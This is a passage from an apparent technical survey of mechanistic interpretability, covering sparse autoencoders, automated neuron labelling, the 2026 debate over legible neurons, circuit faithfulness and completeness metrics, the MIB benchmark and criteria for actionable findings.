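Computing power has since turned out to be the easiest constraint to relax. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Outside researchers can download the results instead of repeating that work. By then, though, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned to practical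 tasks, on which SAEs had given disappointing results.

Longer texts create a separate problem because an ordinary SAE produces a new set of active features for every token. If 100 features are active at a time, a 1,000-token answer yields 100,000 feature activations to read, many of which concern grammar or word choice. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. The same answer would then yield only 100 active features.

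In one example, a model had to name the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. When another language model judged which set of features described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. But the averages lost detail. When the judge had to identify which of ten turns a set of features came from, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

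These preliminary experiments on a model with 7 billion parameters show one way to shorten the list of things to read, but describing a turn doesn't explain how the model produced it. To explain the behavior of an agent that plans, runs a program, reads the result and changes its plan, a researcher would also have to trace causes from one step to the next, partly through files and tools outside the model.

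### Labelling features automatically

Even a modest dictionary has too many features to label by hand. A typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144, and studies often inspect about a hundred manually. Researchers therefore have one language model write the labels and another score them, as Heap and colleagues did. For example, a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" would be labelled "mathematics".

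An explanation of an SAE feature can fail for several reasons, and Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool, to tell them apart. The label may be at fault, for example because it misses a shared spelling pattern, topic or tone. The feature itself may also be at fault, because it activates on passages with no coherent pattern or because the SAE has divided one concept between two features at an arbitrary boundary. A feature for mathematics might then fail to activate on some mathematical terms because another feature covers them. Each feature can look sensible on its own, so testing labels one at a time won't detect this. A low score also doesn't show whether an engineer should rewrite the label or retrain the SAE.

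The model that writes the labels and the model that scores them may miss the same things. DECODE compares descriptions from several models, uses several scores and has a person settle selected cases. Agreement between models is still weak evidence that a description is correct, and Heap and colleagues found with their random networks that high scores alone don't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

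Newer systems investigate neurons as well as label them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used research agents, language models that could run their own experiments, to describe the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. A judge model then used each description in three tests.

- It predicted whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
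- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put the estimates in its place. This undid 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
- It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The effect of a 5% error rate depends on how rarely the neuron is active. Suppose the judge errs equally often on both kinds of text, and a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 50 by mistake and one correctly. The description would be useful for learning what the neuron does, but poor for detecting when it is active. The second test is harder to pass by accident because it measures the effect on the model. In that test, more than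 a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

A description of when a neuron activates can also miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John", and the activating passages look unrelated until someone examines what the neuron contributes to the output.

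### The dispute over legible neurons

The John neuron bears on an argument that spread well beyond the research community in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the idea that single neurons are too tangled to study. He had helped establish that idea at OpenAI, where a project he started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

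Cammarata bases his new estimate on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He says the exact figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing.

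Much of the essay reinterprets the evidence that had persuaded researchers to give up on neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a 19 October report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now interprets the neuron as responding to a V shape that both share. He attributes the many confusing neurons in the network's last layer to flaws in its architecture. In a network with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

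Cammarata proposes that neurons grow by extending what they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is typical, a neuron's training history may explain why it responds to an odd mixture of inputs. Larger models would also be easier to read in one respect. He trained image classifiers across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small one might have a single neuron for cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

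Critics dispute what follows from this. According to the same summary, Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theoretical AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

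The figures of 90% and 0.01% can both be defensible, because they are percentages of different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable job. A person could know the job of every neuron involved in an answer and still not know why the model gave it, just as the researchers who studied Chinchilla identified 45 important parts and then struggled to say what some of them compared. Hilton's figure concerns the workings of the whole model. There is no agreed unit for measuring that percentage, so his figure is better read as a judgement that very little has been explained than as a measurement.

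Tigges and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence in November by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single computational role or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect.

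As with SAEs, whether 2.9% is small depends on the scale used to measure it. Under the curve assumed in the earlier example, a rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.06 would correspond to a model trained with about a third of the compute. That is much better than the tenth in that example, and neurons are already part of the model, so they don't require training a dictionary. Still, the weak activations evidently contribute to the model's performance.

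inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended this test to 23 open models. For each model, the study measured how many neurons have to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, however, so the number needed kept rising.

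| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If a person needed one minute to check each neuron's description, checking those for a single token would take about six weeks of full-time work in the smallest Gemma 3 model and more than two years in the largest. Many neurons would recur on other tokens, so later tokens would take less work, and agents could do much of the checking. But the descriptions still have to be checked, even when each neuron is legible. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included,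 the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

Part of the apparent tidiness may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective because the router had grouped similar tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

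Other work supports the narrower claim that neurons are a reasonable place to start. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

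*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It compares the network's most important neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and that people found easier to interpret. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet's architecture is out of date, as he does for Inception v1. Even so, the result means that not all neural networks have legible neurons, so researchers have to test for them in each kind of model.

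*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) automates the search for small groups of neurons that carry a behaviour together. A group passes if ablating it substantially changes the model's prediction, and keeping it while ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers largely preserves the prediction. One group of six neurons passed together with four others that are always active. The search left many prompts unexplained, either because it missed the right groups or because no small group exists for them.

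How well an explanation holds also depends on the text used to test it. Replying to the two Goodfire pieces in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untried situations, and that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished architectures. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail on unusual text, much as the account of Chinchilla's heads held less well when the labels were random letters. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure with a separate labelling study.

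## Completeness: whether an explanation covers a whole behaviour

A researcher can study one narrow behaviour in a small model, examine every attention head and still leave out something that matters. This nearly happened in the study of grammar in GPT-2 small mentioned earlier. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The paper defined three scores for judging its explanation (faithfulness, completeness and minimality), and later studies of circuits have built on them.

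### The circuit for indirect objects

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues measured how well it does the task by subtracting its score for the other name from its score for the correct name. The average difference was 3.56, at which the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven groups, which together carry out roughly this procedure.

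- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first.
- Previous token heads and induction heads deliver the same information by another route. A previous token head records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before. An induction head at the second "John" finds that record.
- S-inhibition heads carry the information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
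- Name mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary", to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- Backup name mover heads copy the name when the name movers are out of action.

The researchers found these groups by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen recipients without changing what it sends elsewhere. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which contain no indirect object to find. Three name mover heads had a large positive effect on the output, and four S-inhibition heads affected where the name movers attended. The researchers continued tracing effects this way back to the input words.

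Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly, when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The score difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal. Four of these behaved much like name movers, while the others attended to both names equally or favoured "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

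Backups also distort the results of methods that score parts one at a time. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that patching the name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the score difference by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. Ranking parts by these effects would therefore put the backups above the name movers. When the researchers also held various later parts at their normal values to stop them compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The same thing may have happened with Chinchilla's two most influential parts.

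### Three scores for a circuit

Let *F*(*C*) be the average score difference when only the circuit *C* works normally. Wang and colleagues compute it by ablating every head outside the circuit. *M* is the full model, and *C* \ *K* is the circuit without a set of heads *K*.

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|.

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

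Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset *K* of the circuit,

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

should be small. If the model has a backup that the circuit lacks, removing the main heads will hurt the circuit far more than the model, and this difference will be large.

Minimality requires every head to do some work. For each head *v* in the circuit, there should be a set *K* of other heads for which

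|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|

is large. The set *K* is there because of redundancy. A backup head looks useless while the name movers work, so the researcher has to remove the name movers first and then see what happens when the backup goes too. Every head in the circuit passed, in the sense that it changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original performance.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, from both the circuit and the model, the two still performed similarly. The circuit failed a harder test, in which an algorithm built up sets head by head to make the difference in performance as large as possible. The algorithm found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of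 the original performance. These sets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

A smaller circuit that the researchers built for comparison had no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's 0.46, but it failed the completeness test even with random sets. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit.

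All these figures concern attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running normally throughout, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. A complete explanation would also have to include what those later MLPs do.

### Why a faithful circuit can be a poor guide to repair

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a faulty model tends to output a person's home address when given their name. An engineer measures this tendency as the score for the address minus the score for a refusal, and finds a circuit that recovers 90% of it. The engineer then removes the circuit's main parts, *K*, from both the circuit and the full model.

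| | Everything in place | Main parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit alone | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Full model | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The faithfulness gap is 4.0 − 3.6 = 0.4, which looks good. Removing the main parts nearly destroys the circuit's behaviour, but the full model keeps 95% of its tendency to reveal addresses because something outside the circuit also produces it. An engineer who looked only at the top row might wrongly conclude that deleting those parts will fix the model. The incompleteness score for this *K* is |0.4 − 3.8| = 3.4.

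The circuit still correctly describes one way the model produces addresses. Its parts are enough to produce the fault, but deleting them fixes the fault only if it can't occur without them. Before trusting any score computed on the circuit alone, the engineer can easily check this by deleting the parts from the full model and running it on the prompts that triggered the fault.

Not every behaviour has strong backups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports on 75 circuits in Pythia models. When the circuit was removed, accuracy was 0.0% in 69 cases and 0.44% in the other six. However, accuracy can also fall to zero because a circuit includes parts that the model needs for almost any task.

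### How the test affects the score

Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with zeros, averages over many inputs, or the activations from another input (resampling). The choice can determine whether the circuit passes. In the small network described earlier, where *A* and *B* both copy the input and either can turn the output to 1, *A* alone looks sufficient when *B* is set to zero. Resampling *B* shows that *A* is only part of the circuit. If half of all inputs are 1, resampling sets *B* to 1 on half of the inputs that are 0, so the network gets a quarter of all inputs wrong.

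The researcher also decides what to ablate. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one recipient receives. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, varying one choice at a time.

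| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using a mean | Lower, though the drop was significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every word position, not only where the circuit's description calls for it | Lower |
| Use sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than with the other order |
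| Average over more sentences for the mean | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The published circuit specifies edges at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the model did. They write that such a result would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

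The last row of the table can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's score differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.3. Comparing the averages gives 3.5 / 4.1 = 85%, while averaging the percentages gives (80% + 300%) / 2 = 190%. The real scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual sentences.

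Some of these differences arise because the ablation methods test different things. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, including its part in making the model output a name at all. Replacing the head's output with its mean over similar sentences preserves that part and removes only the information about which name to output. Miller and colleagues demonstrated the point on a tiny model that others had compiled from a program, so its workings were known exactly. One of its connections carried only information about word position, which is the same for every input, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier study had counted it as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three search algorithms fell short. Judged against the circuit that matched the ablation method they used, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

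Other differences can lead a researcher to choose the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to check whether the faithfulness score favoured the one that more often gave the model's own answers on new prompts. Among circuits found by four search methods, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test on edited versions of a known circuit for completing a range of years, the error rate was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zeros.

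Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the circuit's altered surroundings. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96. But their standard for the "better" circuit also relies on resampling, so it probably favours resampling over zeros and means.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which the circuit found on each of two tasks was not faithful on the other. A circuit of the same size found on an even mixture of the two tasks was faithful on both. Searching on either task alone would not have indicated that such a circuit existed.

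An explanation may not cover what a model does after even a small change to a sentence. Wang and colleagues mentioned the correct name a second time by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. The researchers had predicted errors, because the circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". The original sentences could not have shown this pattern, and the analysis did not cover it.

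### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test a researcher's list of parts, but not the researcher's description of what each part does. Swapping the descriptions of the induction heads and the name movers would leave all three scores unchanged. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests the descriptions.

1. The researcher states which property of the input each part's output depends on. For a duplicate token head, this might be the position of the first mention of the repeated name.
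2. The test replaces the part's activation with one from another input that has the same property. "When Mary and John went to the store, John" could borrow from "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom". Parts that supposedly don't matter can borrow from any input.
3. The same happens to whatever feeds into that part, back to the words themselves. Each path through the model borrows from its own separately chosen inputs.
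4. If the explanation is right, these replacements shouldn't matter, and the model should perform as well as before.

Wang and colleagues made one exchange of this type, replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the positions had at least 88% of that effect, so the heads do seem to pass on a position rather than a name. Causal scrubbing would simultaneously make all the exchanges that the explanation permits, so an error in any of them could lower the score.

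Miller and colleagues note that this strict test is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, so 12 layers give 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through the attention heads alone.

The test can also pass an explanation that it should reject. An explanation in which every part depends on the entire sentence allows no exchanges except with the same sentence, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. Errors can also cancel out, because the average may hardly change if the exchanges raise the score on some sentences and lower it on others. The test covers only the inputs in the researcher's collection, so a part that matters only on another kind of sentence will look irrelevant, as it would in an ordinary ablation.

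### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 there were many algorithms for finding circuits, but each paper usually compared them on only one or two tasks, using its own score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them under the same conditions. The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It specifies which altered inputs supply the replacement activations, and keeps some test data private.

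The benchmark has two tracks. In circuit localisation, a method ranks a model's parts or connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m* is the score for the correct answer minus the score for the answer to the altered input, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A circuit that does nothing scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1. If *C*ₖ is the circuit with a share *k* of the connections, two summaries cover all the sizes:

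CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that produce the correct answer strongly. CMD (the integrated circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits' performance differs from the model's in either direction, so 0 is best. CMD is more useful for explaining a fault, because a circuit that performs better than the model omits whatever makes the model perform worse.

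The entries differ mainly in how they estimate importance. Exact patching tests each connection separately, which takes many runs. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together, and a refined version averages the gradients over several steps between the original and the altered input. Mask learning trains an adjustable switch for each connection. Information flow routes compare the activations that parts send and receive, without intervention. The table gives the CMD of some of these methods.

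| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching, single gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
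| Averaged gradients, whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Averaging gradients between inputs did best across both summaries. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on too few examples, since it takes so much compute. They also note that it tests each edge alone, so it can miss the combined effect of patching several edges.

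They also tested the methods on a model they had trained to use a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at ranking the edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so even a good method can misrank some of the true edges.

The second track, causal variable localisation, tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result. In "17 + 25", for example, a model might store the fact that it has to carry a one. A method proposes features that represent this. The benchmark then copies the values of those features from "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry, into "17 + 25" and checks whether the answer changes from 42 to 32.

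Distributed alignment search did best overall, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. For the position of the right answer in the school science questions, the average accuracy in Gemma-2 2B was 76% with distributed alignment search, 63% with selected neurons and 54% with selected SAE features. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains directions in the activations specifically to pass this sort of test, using the answer that the researcher is looking for. None of the methods found convincing evidence of carrying, but the models may not do addition that way.

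The benchmark gives a better comparison of methods than the field had before, but its scores don't show whether the model has backups for a circuit, because both circuit summaries measure what the circuit can do by itself and not what the model can do without it. The second track also drops every input that the model gets wrong, and those are the inputs that interest someone who wants to repair it.

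### Later results, and tests that remove the circuit

Researchers soon improved on the first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several rankings raised CPR, and discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples lowered CMD on several tasks. The second method did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however. In January 2026, RelP, a modified gradient method that Arora and colleagues tested alongside their work on neurons, had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two.

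By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains a single ranking of a model's parts to work at every circuit size. At each training step, it picks a random number of parts to keep, replaces most of what the others contribute, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's correct answer. The paper also extends the benchmark, as MIB+, to individual neurons, SAE features and eight more tasks.

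Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. This mismatch raises the score, and half of the range over which CPR is averaged covers circuits with more than 50% of the connections, which are too large to explain much. They propose an additional score that gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether a circuit favours the correct answer, not how strongly.

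Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared Matryoshka's published circuits with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, which patches many parts at once to expose backups. They added up 1 − CMD over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, so a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka scored 1.0, but Matryoshka was better at recovering the behaviour with very small circuits.

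*Slaying the Hydra* also supplies the missing removal test. The "kill" score removes the circuit from the full model and divides the loss in performance by the loss from patching every candidate part. A circuit with strong backups scores near 0. The "net" score then subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the circuits from one version of attribution patching matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks. But their net score was negative on three tasks, because removing them harmed other abilities more than the one under study. An engineer who removed those circuits to delete an unwanted behaviour would also have done a lot of damage to the model's other abilities.

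Methods that are good at recovering a behaviour are not always good at disabling it. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka beat JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in eight, but lost to it on kill in 12 and on net in 13. Each method does best on what it trains for, as Matryoshka trains by patching everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner by patching the circuit itself. However, JuntaLearner's allowance for backups brought only a small gain over a much simpler approach. With default settings, it averaged 0.65 on kill and 0.48 on net, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for patching heads one at a time and tracking the direction of their effects.

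None of these scores measures whether anyone understands what the parts of a circuit do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces what it describes as the first benchmark for this, in which AI agents have to explain a circuit's components and how they work together.

### How complete an explanation has to be

How complete an explanation needs to be depends on its use. The most ambitious use that Lee and colleagues discuss is predicting failures by fully understanding a model's weaknesses. The most demanding version of this is a claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. One experiment can establish that a mechanism exists, but a claim that none exists has to cover everything in the model that could produce the behaviour. The feature dictionaries discussed earlier are far from that complete, since they lacked features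 for many London boroughs.

A high faithfulness score is weak evidence that an explanation is complete, because the score is an average over prompts. If a mechanism acts on one prompt in 10,000, a circuit that omits it can still agree with the model on 99.99% of prompts, and a test set of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers it. A harmful mechanism may well be this rare, particularly if it responds to an unusual instruction.

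Looking for active parts can also miss parts that matter. The backup name movers had little influence on the output until the main heads were removed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability, warns that methods which favour a few clearly interpretable parts may overlook inactive ones, as well as mechanisms spread thinly over many parts. In principle, a researcher could leave some parts of a model unexplained by proving that they can't contribute to the dangerous behaviour. But the proof would have to cover inputs that nobody has thought of, and the experiments in this section all use prompts that researchers chose.

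An engineer can sometimes fix a known fault without a complete explanation of the behaviour, by finding a place where a change stops the fault. The four S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit are such a place. When Wang and colleagues gave these heads reversed information about which name was repeated and where, the score difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Removing the three name movers, which act directly on the output, had reduced the difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues could therefore control the behaviour through the S-inhibition heads, although they could not explain why those heads attend where they do.

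To guide a repair, an explanation has to cover whatever could bring the fault back. After removing a set of parts, an engineer can repeat the search on the altered model to see which parts now produce the fault, as Wang and colleagues did when they found backups. The second search should include prompts with new wordings and situations, since a backup that is inactive on the original prompts may still produce the fault on others.

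## Usefulness: how it is defined, measured and disputed

Wang and colleagues could make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name by changing four attention heads, but they didn't use their circuit to improve the model. Orgad and colleagues classify early circuit studies of this kind as work that recommends no specific action. They consider such research necessary because others can build on it, but they want researchers to track whether a finding has led anyone to act on it.

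### A definition in terms of decisions

Under one definition, an interpretability study is actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An insight can be a finding, a method or an explanation of a mechanism. An action is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight. Making a model safer or more accurate is an outside goal, but producing a better circuit isn't.

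Orgad and colleagues grade studies on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a study describes the action it proposes. A remark that the results "could inform safety research" scores very low, and a full specification scores high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works, so a study that specifies a procedure nobody has tried scores high on concreteness but low on validation. Their examples of studies that score high on both include a 2025 project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

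The hardest condition to check is that the person would not have made the same decision without the explanation. If an engineer was going to retrain a model anyway, an explanation that supports retraining did not change the decision. Researchers therefore have to compare the decisions people make with and without the explanation. The experiment with fraud analysts included this comparison, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the losses.

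Researchers also disagree about which outside goals should count. Some accept only safety, and see performance improvements as a risk because they make AI more capable. Orgad and colleagues count both safety and performance, so a finding that improves performance can be a success by their definition and a harm by the narrower one.

### Four criteria applied to one repair

When the action changes a model's output, Orgad and colleagues propose four criteria.

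- **Gain over baselines.** The repair should beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. Comparing interpretability methods only with each other is, in their phrase, "grading on a curve".
- **Mechanistic faithfulness.** Changing the parts named in the explanation should change the behaviour as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour alone. This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which measures what the named parts can do by themselves.
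- **Generalisation.** The finding should hold for other inputs, training runs or models without anyone having to rediscover it.
- **Specificity.** The named part should explain the behaviour better than alternatives do, and changing it should not affect other abilities.

An invented example shows how these can differ. An online shop uses a language model to answer customers. Some customers falsely say that an employee promised them a refund, and the model agrees with 30% of these claims. An engineer compares the model's activations when it accepts a false claim with those when it checks the order record, finds a direction that separates the two, and subtracts it while the model runs. A colleague instead adds one sentence to the model's instructions, telling it to check the record before confirming any promise.

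| | No change | Direction subtracted | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with false claims in chats | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| Agrees with false claims in emails | 31% | 27% | 7% |
| Agrees with true claims | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Answers other questions correctly | 91% | 90% | 91% |

The engineer also tries adding the direction, and the model then agrees with 70% of false claims in chats. Adding a random direction of the same size leaves the rate at 29%.

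The repair passes on mechanistic faithfulness, because subtracting the direction lowers the rate, adding it raises the rate, and other behaviour hardly changes. It also passes on specificity, because a random direction has almost no effect and the model keeps its other abilities. It fails on generalisation, because it barely works on emails. Perhaps a different mechanism produces the behaviour in emails, or the direction partly represents the informal style of a chat. The repair also does worse than the baseline, the added sentence, which takes a minute to write.

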